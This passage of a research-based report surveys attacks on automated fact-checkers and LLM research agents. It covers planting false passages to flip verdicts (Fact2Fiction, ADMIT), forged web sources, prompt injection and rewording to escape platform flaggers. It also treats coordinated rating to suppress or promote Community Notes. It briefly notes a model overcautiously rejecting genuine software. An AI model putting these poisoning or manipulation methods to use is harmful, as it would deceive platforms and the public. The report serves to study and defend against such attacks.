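He et al. report an advantage over PoisonedRAG of "8.9%–21.2%". These are percentage-point differences on DEFAME and InFact, equivalent to relative increases of 27% and 50%.

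Fact2Fiction also needed far fewer passages than PoisonedRAG, which required a 16% budget to match what Fact2Fiction achieved with 2% on DEFAME and 1% on InFact. Some verdicts that did not reverse still changed to Not Enough Information or conflicting evidence. Counting every wrong verdict, Fact2Fiction corrupted 55.8% of DEFAME's verdicts at the 1% budget and 74.7% at 8%. This total is more relevant than the reversal rate for an attacker who only wants a false claim to escape refutation.

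### What a published justification gives away

Fact2Fiction uses the justification both to word its false answers and to decide how many passages each question gets. He et al. removed these uses one at a time.

At the 1% budget, wording the answers without the justification lowered success by only 1.5 points on DEFAME and 2.6 on InFact. Spreading the passages evenly over the questions lowered it by 7.8 points on DEFAME and 12.4 on InFact, which removed nearly all of Fact2Fiction's advantage over PoisonedRAG on DEFAME and left it slightly behind on InFact. An attacker with only eight passages for as many as ten questions benefits greatly from knowing which question decides the verdict. At the 8% budget, the attacker has about 66 passages, enough to cover every question, and splitting them evenly lowered success by only 3 to 4 points.

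The 12.4 points probably overstate what an operator would gain by hiding that information. An attacker who could not read the justification could still guess that a question about the text of the Food Bill matters more than one about the public's reaction to it, and could assign it more passages. The total help from justifications could still be larger than either figure, because He and colleagues never removed both uses together.

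At the larger budget, guessing the system's searches contributed more to the attack's success than anything in the justification. Without that step, the attack's success on DEFAME fell by 14.2 points.

Transparency therefore does trade off against security, but less than the overall success of Fact2Fiction suggests, and the trade-off matters most when attackers can plant only a few passages. Hiding the justification also makes review harder, because a human fact-checker may need it to notice that a verdict rests on one doubtful page. The sources and explanation are also much of the reason the public uses an evidence pointer.

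### ADMIT

Wu and colleagues developed ADMIT, an attack that gets no feedback from its target, so secrecy would not have stopped it. The attacker searches the web for evidence that a fact-checker would probably find and uses another language model as a stand-in verifier. A generator writes a false passage, and the stand-in judges the claim using both the passage and the genuine evidence. If the verdict doesn't flip, the generator tries again, for up to 50 rounds. Every three rounds it discards its record of failed attempts, because a model that is shown many of its own failures tends to make only small edits.

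One target was the false claim that Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands. Passages that flatly denied Amsterdam's status or told stories about historical reforms failed. The passage that worked described Amsterdam as the constitutional capital but The Hague as the de facto capital. The stand-in fact-checker could then return the false verdict without contradicting the genuine evidence.

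Wu and colleagues took 100 claims from each of four benchmarks, covering general knowledge (FEVER), science (SciFact), climate change (Climate-FEVER) and health (HealthVer). They planted five passages per claim and tested 11 models. The attack's average success rate was 86% when the system retrieved five passages and 75% when it retrieved ten. Planted passages could make up all of the evidence when the system retrieved five passages, but at most half when it retrieved ten, so the 75% rate is a better measure of whether false evidence can outweigh genuine evidence.

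ADMIT reversed 58% of one Llama model's verdicts on FEVER claims by planting a single passage among 5.4 million. With five passages planted and ten retrieved, it beat PoisonedRAG by an average of 13.8 points across three models. The retriever found almost all the passages planted by both attacks, so the gain came from their content. When Wu and colleagues removed the web evidence and the stand-in verifier from ADMIT, its success rate on FEVER against OpenAI's o1-mini fell by about 32 points. Most of the attacks that no longer succeeded produced a verdict of Not Enough Information.

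ADMIT worked even better against an agent that wrote its own searches, with success rates between 88% and 94%. This seems at odds with the protection that DEFAME and InFact had against PoisonedRAG. One likely reason for the difference is that ADMIT begins each passage with search queries derived from the claim, which resemble the ones an agent would write. The claims may also have been too simple for an agent to split, such as "Betsy Hodges became the mayor of Minneapolis in 2014".

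Justifications were the weakest part of the attack. Every successful attack produced a justification that stated the false verdict, but some hedged, and Wu and colleagues did not require the reasoning to support the verdict. In one case o1-mini returned the verdict Refuted, even though its explanation rejected the planted passage and agreed with the genuine evidence. A fact-checker who read that explanation would probably catch the error, but a system that flags claims automatically would act on the label.

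### What the ADMIT experiments leave untested

Wu and colleagues used only claims that GPT-4o had judged correctly from genuine evidence, which keeps most of GPT-4o's existing mistakes out of its results. But they gave the same claims to the other ten models without checking those models' original verdicts, so some apparent successes may be mistakes the models would have made anyway. The attack success rate against GPT-4o alone averaged about 84% with five retrieved passages and 68% with ten, so the possible inflation is small with five passages and perhaps several points with ten.

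The selection could also make the attack look weaker than it is, because it mostly leaves out claims that the system cannot settle. In a separate test on FEVER, ADMIT succeeded on 52% of the claims that GPT-4o got right both with and without retrieved evidence, and on 98% of the claims for which GPT-4o answered Not Enough Information both times. Du and colleagues also found that unsettled claims were the easiest to attack.

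Wu and colleagues simulated the planting by appending the passages to offline copies of the collections, where no Wikipedia editor could delete them and no search engine had to rank them. The verifiers also judged the text alone, whereas real systems may see the publisher, web address and date. A model might discount an unknown website however well its text answers the genuine evidence. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this.

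### SearchGEO and the much lower rates

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, June 2026) showed models the web addresses and titles of forged pages, and most attack success rates were low. Its framework, SearchGEO, gave 13 recent models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and the attacker wanted the model to recommend a particular product or service. Each question ran once with clean search results and six times with different manipulations, for a total of 308 cases per model. On the manipulated cases, the attack success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

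Newer models may well be better at weighing evidence, but we can't tell by how much from these percentages, because the studies differ in almost every other way too. A cautious model asked to recommend a product can pick a familiar brand from many options, while a verifier has to rule on the claim it is given. SearchGEO replaced at most three of ten search results, while ADMIT planted five passages. ADMIT also revised its passages against a stand-in verifier, whereas Chen and colleagues generated their pages with a language model and checked them by hand for quality.

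SearchGEO only partly tests agents on the open web. The agents received cached results from real Google searches and could run some live searches, but the framework guaranteed the forged pages a place among the results for the target question. The low rates therefore cannot be explained by difficulty in getting those pages into search results.

The overall rates also average strong attacks with weak ones. Text hidden in a page's code succeeded less than 3% of the time on average. The most effective method combined a forged authoritative source, a review that cited it, and a forum post that cited both. It succeeded 37.2% of the time across the 13 models and 75.0% of the time against Gemini 3.5 Flash. Three forged sites that appeared to agree independently succeeded 72.7% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack, so the models do differ in how vulnerable they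 are.

The attack succeeded much more often when apparently separate sources agreed. In a follow-up on Gemini 3 Flash, it succeeded 39% of the time with one forged site, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single institutional source or changing the forged pages' position in the results made almost no difference. If fact-checkers behave similarly, eight passages on one website may be less effective than three on different sites, so measuring a poisoning budget only in passages could mislead.

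A model's resistance on one task may not carry over to another. Only 0.8% of the attacks in the main test succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini, apparently because it searched little and relied on what it had learned in training. But when asked which add-on to install for an AI agent, it accepted invented ones in 17 of 18 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none, but with clean search results it also rejected a genuine piece of software, or add-ons for it, in 8 of 10 cases. A fact-checker that behaved this way would resist planted evidence but might also refuse to support true claims about unfamiliar subjects.

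### False evidence and hidden instructions

Knowledge poisoning supplies false information from which the model infers a verdict, whereas prompt injection plants text instructing the model to return a particular one. *Attacks by Content* (2025) argues that false information can subvert an agent without any malicious instruction.

Planted instructions succeeded less often than planted false facts in all of these tests. In Wu and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, with five passages planted and ten retrieved, prompt injection succeeded on 5% to 11% of claims, depending on the benchmark, compared with 59% to 82% for ADMIT. Chen and colleagues hid instructions and false facts in the same parts of a page. On Gemini 3 Flash, the instructions succeeded 2.3% of the time and the false facts 18.2%.

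An instruction to return a certain verdict does not look much like evidence, so a retriever or reranker may leave it out. Yang and colleagues' reranker cut the success rate of prompt injection from 67.2% to 2.4%. Even when a system retrieves the instruction, the model may not follow it, because developers train models to resist such instructions. That seems to have happened in DEFAME. At the 1% budget, planted instructions made up 43% of the evidence it retrieved but reversed only 19.3% of verdicts, hardly more than the 17.8% reversed by planting a bare statement of the false conclusion. Planting more instructions can even make the attack less successful. With one Llama model on FEVER, the success rate fell from 39% with one planted instruction to 14% with five.

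The instructions in these comparisons were fairly plain, and a more inventive attacker might write more effective ones. But a filter that detects only instructions would miss the passages from Fact2Fiction and ADMIT, which contain none.

### Later tests on 2026 models

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) report much less reassuring results for recent models in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, published a month after SearchGEO. They tested two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models, on 100 research tasks. For every task, they chose a false conclusion and generated documents that supported it. None of the final reports adopted the false conclusion when no document was planted, but an average of 54.7% did when one was. Planting more documents made little difference, and the rate peaked at 61.0% with three.

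One of the models, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, was also tested in SearchGEO, where 9.1% of all attacks and 31.8% of the strongest kind succeeded against it. In Zhu and colleagues' main setting, with three documents styled as papers from respected institutions, it adopted the false conclusion in 60% of reports with one agent and 65% with the other. The model's age cannot explain the difference, but the task, the planted documents and the surrounding software all changed, and any of them could be responsible. Some of the false conclusions concerned methods or events that do not exist, which genuine sources may not mention.

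Presentation had a large effect. Documents styled as academic papers succeeded 61.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for social media posts. Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one planted document and 54% with three. Zhu and colleagues had to supply those documents as local files, which the system may weight more heavily than pages it finds itself.

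None of this measures verdicts on claims. *GPE* (2026) is closer, because it keeps each claim fixed and raises the share of poisoned evidence step by step. Running the same test on older and newer models, with the same claims and forgeries, would help show how much of the gap between ADMIT and SearchGEO comes from the models.

Zhu and colleagues kept a planted document only if five models with search access had each checked it and rejected it as misleading. Three of those models later ran the agents, and they often adopted a document's conclusion while writing a longer report, even though they had rejected it when checking it was their only task. Timing seems to be part of the reason. When the document arrived before the research began, 40.5% of reports adopted its conclusion, but when it arrived just before the final writing stage, 85.5% did, presumably because no later search could contradict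 it. A fact-checker that answers several sub-questions and then merges the answers could make the same mistake if its last search returns a forged document.

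## Escaping or provoking a label from an automatic flagger

An automatic flagger can hide a post as soon as it produces a wrong verdict, before anyone reads the justification. When a research agent adopts a forged conclusion, that conclusion still has to convince the person reading the report. An attacker targeting a flagger only has to move a post across the operator's threshold for flagging.

### From post to penalty

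The process starts when someone publishes a post or reports one. Software picks out the claim and a model gives it a score, s. In a system with three verdicts, s could be the probability that the verifier assigns to Refuted. The operator has chosen a threshold, t, and the system flags the post if

s ≥ t

The platform then applies a separate rule to decide whether to put a warning label on a flagged post, show it to fewer people (demotion) or remove it.

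Whether an attack succeeds depends partly on the flagger's threshold. In the example from Przybyła and colleagues, replacing "Despite" with "Given" lowered a sentence's propaganda score from about 0.95 to about 0.45. The altered sentence would escape a flagger with a threshold of 0.5. A flagger with a threshold of 0.4 would still catch it, but would also flag more innocent sentences.

Przybyła and colleagues report that major platforms use text classifiers both to filter posts before human review and to make decisions without it. Not all such classifiers check facts. In the researchers' test on hyperpartisan news, the classifier sees a whole article but no outside source, so it can learn only from how the article is written. Rewording the article can change the verdict of such a filter, but planting evidence elsewhere has no effect. The researchers imagine a foreign actor whose false headline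 about radioactive dust "approaching" is blocked, and who resubmits it with "coming" instead.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues found few papers proposing automated moderation, and half of those would let an algorithm remove whatever it classified as false. Readers cannot judge removed content for themselves. Schlichtkrull and colleagues add that biased algorithms, or owners who misuse them, could distort which content is removed.

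A flag can also affect the whole account. Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025, which covers its services in the EU, says that advertisers who repeatedly post material that fact-checkers rate False or Altered may face advertising restrictions. A rival who provoked several false flags could therefore get a business's advertising restricted, as well as reduce the reach of a few posts.

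### One human verdict, many posts

Professional fact-checkers cannot rate every copy of a rumour, so platforms use software to extend their verdicts to other copies. The software turns a rated image or text into a numerical fingerprint, compares new posts with it and applies the same label to any post that is similar enough. Facebook reported that in April 2020 it put warnings on about 50 million COVID-19 posts using some 7,500 fact-checking articles, or roughly 6,700 posts per article.

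A system that matches new posts to fact-checked ones needs a similarity threshold. If the threshold is too strict, people can escape a label by cropping a picture, and if it is too loose, the system also labels posts that make the opposite claim. Facebook's engineers illustrated this in 2020 with two nearly identical pictures, one claiming that COVID-19 is found in toilet paper and the other that it isn't.

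A loose match could also help someone who wants to provoke a false flag. Suppose the residents in the tap water example share a poster with the correct lead reading. The company's supporters circulate a copy with the reading multiplied by ten, and a fact-checker rightly rates the copy False. If the software treats the two posters as the same image, it also labels the residents' poster False, even though the attacker planted no evidence.

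### What each attacker needs

Someone spreading a falsehood only has to keep s below t, and a verdict of Not Enough Information usually does that. They can therefore succeed by camouflaging the evidence, without planting a false version of it.

An operator could close this gap by penalising unresolved posts as well. TikTok's guidelines have done this in part, keeping some potentially harmful claims out of the main recommendation feed while fact-checkers review them. But an attacker could then provoke a false flag by hiding evidence. The water company would no longer need a Refuted verdict on the residents' warning, because it could disguise the documents that confirm it. Even without an attacker, many true posts about local events would be penalised because nothing online confirms them yet.

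Flaggers usually label a post only when the verdict is Refuted. An attacker who wants a false flag on someone else's post can't change its wording, so they have to manipulate the evidence or the matching. But they can choose the target, and an opponent who posts often will probably make some true claims that already score close to the threshold for a flag.

Visible labels help both attackers because a test post from a spare account shows whether an attempt worked. If each rewording of a rumour has a 10% chance of escaping, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of twenty versions escapes is

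1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Versions of the same claim tend to fail for the same reasons, so the real figure would be lower. But the attacker learns from each failure and needs to spread only the version that worked.

Advertisers can learn whether an ad passes a platform's review before the public sees it. Meta reports that it holds each ad for 24 hours while automated tools and people review it. Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) describes a test in which the organisation submitted 15 ads to Facebook containing disinformation about Brazil's October election and made sure that none went live. Meta's review missed more than half of them. Fifteen ads are too few to estimate the miss rate reliably, but a propagandist could follow the same steps to learn which ads get through.

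### Thresholds and base rates

Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 posts, of which 1% are false. Its flagger catches 90% of the false posts and wrongly flags 2% of the true ones:

10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000 correct flags

990,000 × 0.02 = 19,800 wrong flags

The flagger classifies almost 98% of posts correctly, yet more than two-thirds of the posts it flags are true. True posts outnumber false ones by 99 to 1, so even with a small error rate on true posts, it wrongly flags many of them.

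The balance between correct and wrong flags changes if the platform checks only suspicious posts. If 10% of the posts in that pool are false, the same flagger would make 90,000 correct flags and 18,000 wrong ones. An attacker might therefore report an opponent's true posts in bulk to get them into the pool. Meta states that the number of reports affects neither its decisions nor its response times. If so, repeated reports of the same post would be useless, but the first might still get it checked.

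If people spreading falsehoods reword their posts and cut detection from 90% to 60%, missed falsehoods rise from 1,000 to 4,000. The total number of flags falls only from 28,800 to 25,800, so an operator who watches that total might not notice the change. A drop of this size is realistic, because the DECEIVE-AFC rewordings fooled the DEFAME system on 31.4% of claims, and losing that share of a 90% detection rate leaves about 62%.

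The operator could respond by lowering the threshold. The table below shows the downside, assuming that the scores of true and false posts follow bell curves of equal width and that evasion shifts the curve for false posts towards the one for true posts. Each row uses a lower threshold than the row above it.

| True posts wrongly flagged | Wrong flags | Missed falsehoods, no evasion | Missed falsehoods, with evasion |
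|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,950 | 2,240 | 6,060 |
| 2% | 19,800 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 5% | 49,500 | 450 | 2,540 |
| 15.3% | 151,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

To get missed falsehoods back down to 1,000, the operator would have to accept about 151,000 wrong flags. Real scores will not follow bell curves, so the exact numbers mean little, but any flagger that makes errors faces this trade-off. Evasion can therefore hurt people who post true claims if the platform responds by flagging more aggressively.

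Targeted false flags are much harder to see in such totals. Fifty manipulated verdicts would raise wrong flags from 19,800 to 19,850. A victim who complained of sabotage would look like the thousands of other people whose posts the system had misjudged.

### What a warning label does

The harm from a wrong or missing flag depends on how readers respond to labels. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments in which 14,133 participants judged true and false news posts. Participants saw either no warnings or warnings on a high proportion of the false posts. On average, the warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing of them by 24.7%. These are relative reductions, so people who would have shared 40 false headlines would share about 30.

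Martel and Rand also developed a measure of trust in fact-checkers and validated it in a separate study of 1,000 people. Among people with the least trust, warnings still reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%. Escaping a label therefore helps someone spread a falsehood even among people who distrust fact-checkers, though less than among people who trust them.

Labels seem to work less well on claims that people have already heard many times. In *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments*, Blanchar and Norris (2024) tested "disputed" tags on Donald Trump's false claims about the 2020 election, and their results led them to question whether such tags work against widely spread misinformation. Wording and presentation also matter. Martel and Rand's review of earlier research, *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, found that the size of the benefit depended on how platforms implemented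 the labels and what they labelled.

The effect of the label's source is less clear. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the evidence as mixed, although in one earlier experiment fact-checkers' labels were broadly better than others at deterring people from sharing false news. The Martel and Rand figures are for warnings from professional fact-checkers, so a label that a platform attributes to its own software might have a different effect.

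For a rough estimate using the example of a million posts, suppose each post would get 100 shares without a warning, and a warning cuts sharing by 24.7% whether or not the post is true. The 9,000 correct flags then prevent about 222,000 shares of false posts, and the 19,800 wrong flags prevent about 489,000 shares of true ones. Evasion lets through another 74,000 shares of false posts. If the platform removed flagged posts instead, all three figures would be about four times as large.

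The weakest assumption here is that warnings affect true posts as much as false ones, because the pooled experiments tested warnings on false posts. DeVerna and colleagues' experiment with headlines suggests that wrong verdicts lower belief in true claims, but it doesn't establish how large the effect on sharing is.

### What a missing label suggests

A label on one post can change how people read the posts around it. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Implied Truth Effect* that readers may take the lack of a warning as a sign that fact-checkers have approved a headline. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that this inference is "actually perfectly rational", because readers cannot tell an approved headline from an unchecked one.

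A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why. Let π be a reader's initial belief that a headline is true and q the chance that a false headline gets a warning. If true headlines never get one, then

P(true | no warning) = π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − q))

A reader who thinks a headline has a 50% chance of being true, and that 40% of false headlines get warnings, should raise that estimate to 62.5% if the headline has no warning. If fact-checkers also mark the true headlines they have checked, an unmarked headline has probably not been checked, and the reader should stay at 50%. The effect has the same direction in the full model, which allows for mistakes by fact-checkers.

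In their first study, Pennycook and colleagues showed 24 political headlines, half of them false, to 5,271 Americans recruited online. The control group saw no warnings, while the other group saw Facebook's label at the time, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", on six of the twelve false headlines. Participants rated the headlines' accuracy on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

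| Headline | No warnings shown | Warnings on half the false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| False, with warning | 0.220 | 0.187 |
| False, without warning | 0.220 | 0.229 |
| True, without warning | 0.530 | 0.542 |

The rise for unlabelled headlines was about a third as large as the fall for labelled ones. Both effects were small, perhaps because many participants overlooked the label or did not understand it. Of the participants asked what a missing warning meant, 21.5% answered that fact-checkers had checked and verified the headline.

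The second study asked 1,568 people who shared political content online which headlines they would consider sharing. The implied truth effect appeared again when three-quarters of the false headlines carried a large red "FALSE" stamp. In a third group, which also saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly.

The evidence for the effect is reasonably good within these studies. The first combined five sessions with the same design, and the second found the effect with a different label and a different question. The researchers departed from their preregistered analysis in the first study for a sound statistical reason, and they report that the original analysis gave similar results. But one team ran both studies and recruited everyone through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Martel and Rand's pooled results are not a replication, because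 their main question was whether warnings reduce belief in false headlines overall.

If the first study's estimates applied at any level of coverage, warnings would increase average belief in false headlines whenever fewer than about 26% of those headlines carried a warning. That figure is probably too high, because the effect of a missing warning depends on the coverage that readers imagine. A reader who knows that warnings are rare should infer little from a missing one. In the formula, a q of 3% raises a belief of 50% only to 50.8%.

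Evasion makes the effect worse. By the same estimates, warnings on 90% of false headlines would lower average belief in false headlines by 0.028, and warnings on 60% would lower it by 0.015. Detection falls by a third, but the benefit falls by almost half, because each false headline that escapes a warning also becomes slightly more believable.

"TRUE" labels would remove this advantage but give attackers a new incentive to plant evidence for a Supported verdict, because the platform would then visibly endorse the falsehood. Without these labels, a Supported verdict helps someone spreading a falsehood no more than Not Enough Information does.

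### Wrongful flags on record

The best-known wrongful flags came from errors or disputed judgements. In March 2020, Facebook removed legitimate news articles about the coronavirus, and Facebook executive Guy Rosen blamed a bug in an anti-spam system.

Software that matches posts against a bank of prohibited images can repeat one mistake many times. Meta wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to such a bank, and its software then removed copies of the cartoon. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, reported in 2022 that 215 people had appealed and 98% of them had won. Each successful appeal restored one post, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board. The rule concerned dangerous organisations, not misinformation, but a mistaken fact-check could spread in the same way.

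In 2021 the medical journal The BMJ published an article investigating a company that had run some of the sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. Lead Stories, a fact-checking partner of Facebook, rated the article as missing context. The BMJ's editors called the fact-check inaccurate, and Lead Stories stood by it. Better protection against tampering would not have resolved the dispute, which was over human judgement.

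Nobody has shown that manipulation caused any of these flags, but this is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Outsiders seldom learn why a platform flagged a particular post, and a successful false flag looks like an ordinary mistake.

### Meta and other platforms in 2026

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its partnerships with professional fact-checkers in the US, and the programme closed that April. According to El Venezolano Houston, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that crowd-written Community Notes would appear instead and carry no penalties. Attackers on Meta's services therefore no longer have a professional fact-check label to escape or provoke for posts in the US.

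Meta still removes some misinformation there, including falsehoods likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes, according to its *Community Notes PAO* (updated June 2026). An attacker who can make a true post look like one of these can still get it removed. Some critics worry more about the falsehoods Meta will miss. *US lawmakers slam Meta's election safeguards* (IANS, 2026) reports that 19 members of Congress criticised the end of fact-checking and the company's growing reliance on AI before the 2026 elections.

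Meta's Community Notes now cover few of the claims that professionals debunk. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found a note on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under its old fact-checking programme. Both can be true, since the notes may cover different posts.

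Meta still uses fact-checkers in many places outside the US. In the EU, certified fact-checking organisations rate posts as False, Altered, Partly False or Missing Context, though Meta says it is still reviewing whether to continue these practices. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026) reports that Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026. Fact-checking there has not changed yet, but Meta plans to move away from it if the tests go well.

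The published figures give little idea of how many posts in the EU carry a label. Meta did not sign up to the relevant measure, and its report lists "N/A" for actions under it. For advertising, the summary gives more than 6 million ads removed under the misinformation policy in six months, but a table covering health misinformation, inauthentic behaviour and interference with voting or censuses gives just over 250,000. The two figures probably cover different policies, and neither includes an error rate.

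Other large platforms also limit their use of professional verdicts. X relies on crowd-written notes, and Google told the European Commission in January 2025 that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube.

### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people in the EU rights when a platform restricts their posts. Under Article 17, a platform that removes or demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules must give the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automated means. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge through the platform's own system, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decision does not bind the platform, and they can still go to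 court.

These rights apply more clearly to removal and demotion than to warnings. The Act's list of restrictions covers visibility, payments, accounts and access to the service, but does not mention labels. Someone whose post carries a warning but loses no reach may therefore have a weaker case, even though the experiments suggest that the warning reduces belief and sharing.

Meta also lets users dispute a rating with the fact-checker that issued it. That makes sense if the fact-checker misjudged the post. But if the software wrongly matched the post to another one that the fact-checker had rated correctly, the complaint goes to an organisation that may never have seen the disputed post.

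The duty to explain demotions makes probing easier. The notice helps honest posters appeal, but attackers can also use it to learn that their latest version failed. The Act generally forbids platforms from avoiding this problem by demoting posts secretly, with an exception for deceptive high-volume commercial content.

Appeals are also slow compared with the short time a post is relevant. If the company hides the residents' warning about their water on Monday and restores it on Friday, people can't see it during the days when it matters most. An appeal also starts only when somebody knows there is something to contest. The residents will know because they get a notice, but nobody is notified about the 4,000 falsehoods that the flagger missed.

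## Manipulating the ratings that decide which crowd-written notes appear

Users write corrections to misleading posts on X and, in the US, on Meta's services. In Community Notes, which X began as a pilot in January 2021, volunteers write short notes with links to sources, and other volunteers rate each note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. An algorithm uses those ratings to select the notes that everyone sees. X has also let AI systems write notes since September 2025.

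This makes Community Notes partly automated. People judge the evidence, and software weights each person's judgement. The core of that software uses only ratings, not the note or its sources. An attacker who cannot change the claim or the evidence can still submit ratings.

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) explains that X displays a note only if it calls the post misleading. Suppressing a note therefore has the same effect as escaping an automatic flagger, and getting a poor note displayed on a true post amounts to a false flag. The company in the tap water example might want a note calling the residents' warning misleading and no note under its own denial.

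### How the algorithm scores a note

The algorithm counts a Helpful rating as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. It models the rating that user u gives note n as

rating ≈ μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating across the system and i_u is how lenient this rater usually is. The software also uses patterns of agreement between raters to place each rater (f_u) and each note (f_n) on a scale of viewpoints, which usually resembles a left-right political scale. The product f_u × f_n is high when rater and note are on the same side, so it accounts for the support a note gets from people expected to like it. The note's helpfulness score, i_n, measures the support that the other terms don't explain. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual threshold for display as 0.40.

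Suppose two notes each get 100 ratings, 80 of them Helpful. Each rater is at either 0.5 or −0.5 on the viewpoint scale and has average leniency.

| | Helpful ratings at 0.5 | Helpful ratings at −0.5 | Total Helpful | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0.17 |
| Note B | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80% | 0.42 |

A majority vote would publish both notes, but the algorithm publishes only Note B. Suppose μ and average leniency are each 0.17, the values Selvam and colleagues use. A Helpful rating is then 0.66 above the model's prediction based on the rater alone, and a Not Helpful rating is 0.34 below it. The algorithm in effect fits a straight line to these differences, plotted against the raters' viewpoints, and the note's score is the line's height at the neutral viewpoint, zero. Note A's line rises from −0.34 on one side to 0.66 on the other, which gives it a score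 of 0.16. Note B's line is flat, with a score of 0.46.

The scores in the table differ slightly from those heights because the algorithm penalises large values. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty on the score works like nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. With ten ratings in the same proportions, Note B would score 0.24 and stay hidden. It would need about 60 ratings to reach the threshold. The penalty protects against a handful of friends approving a note, but it also keeps many decent notes hidden because they never get enough ratings.

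### Suppressing a good note

Most notes stay hidden without an attack. About 88% are stuck in the category Needs More Ratings, according to DiResta (2026) in *Briefing*. Honest disagreement can also keep notes hidden. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a claim that officials had rigged the ballot count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement all disputed it, and people and AI systems wrote notes, but none of the notes got through the rating process.

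Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, measured the added effect of deliberate suppression. They ran X's published code on simulated ratings so that they would know how helpful each note really was. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed among notes and raters much as on X. The "bad" raters marked down helpful notes from one side of the viewpoint scale and rated everything else honestly.

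When about 20% of raters coordinated to mark down helpful notes from one side, the algorithm published none of those notes, while helpful notes from the other side were hardly affected. If honest raters were polarised or rated mostly notes from their own side, bad raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes with as few as 5% of all raters. The whole system failed when about 12% of raters marked down every helpful note without coordinating.

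X has a filter that should catch manipulative raters. It drops raters whose ratings match the final outcome less than two-thirds of the time. But once there are enough manipulative raters, they change the outcomes, and their ratings start to look accurate.

The simulated attackers are too capable, because they always recognise a helpful note and its slant, but they are also inefficient, because they are scattered at random among all raters instead of concentrating on the notes they care about. Twenty percent of the 1.15 million raters in X's data would be 230,000 accounts, a huge operation that would silence one side entirely. But the simulated notes averaged 92 ratings, so 20% is only about 18 hostile ratings per note. The simulated data contained only ratings, so safeguards on X that use other information, such as the reasons raters give, could not operate. Even with no bad raters, the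 algorithm left 30% to 40% of helpful notes unpublished, so an attack accounts for only part of the total.

Laprevotte tested attacks on single notes, using real ratings and a reimplementation of X's core scorer. He added ratings from coordinated accounts with an established rating history to 10,000 published notes and 10,000 pending ones.

| Coordinated accounts, at most | Published notes suppressed | Pending notes promoted |
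|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 82.9% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 92.6% | 66.5% |

Suppressing a published note is far easier than getting a pending one published, probably because most published notes only just pass the threshold. Their median score in the reimplementation was 0.416. One hostile rating can push a published note back below the threshold, while a pending note may be far below it.

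These percentages are too high to apply directly to X. The reimplementation approved only about 60% of the notes that the real core scorer published. It also left out several filters and a second scorer, added in late 2025, that can publish notes on its own. X also lets a published note's score fall slightly, in some cases to 0.39, before hiding the note. This would keep some notes visible after one hostile rating, but few after ten.

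An attacker can do most of the damage by holding a note back for an extra day, even if honest raters later restore it. Notes that appear arrive on average 26 hours after the post, when most people who will see the post have already seen it.

At least one group seems to have tried to manipulate Community Notes ratings. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes coordinated rating that appears to have reduced the number of visible notes on 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and other accounts linked to the Conservative Party. Nobody knows who ran the operation. Indicator says it may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes.

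### Manufacturing agreement for a poor note

To get a poor note published, an attacker has to imitate agreement between people who usually disagree. Selvam and colleagues, a team from Stanford and X, worked out how to do this. The attacker first gives each account a political identity by rating old notes as a person with that viewpoint would. Once the accounts appear to span the political spectrum, they all rate the target note Helpful.

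For the first step, an attacker must know where a note will land on the scale. X publishes its code and rating data with a 48-hour delay, so attackers can run the algorithm themselves and train a small model to predict a note's position from its text. In a simulation, 100 fake accounts that each rated 100 notes using these predictions ended up spread between −0.4 and 0.4. X provides this nearly white-box access to its code and data so that outsiders can check the system. Truong and colleagues point out that Meta and TikTok give researchers no such access, which makes their versions harder to probe and audit.

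Selvam and colleagues then took real notes less than two weeks old, whose status could still change, and counted how many added ratings each would need to pass 0.40.

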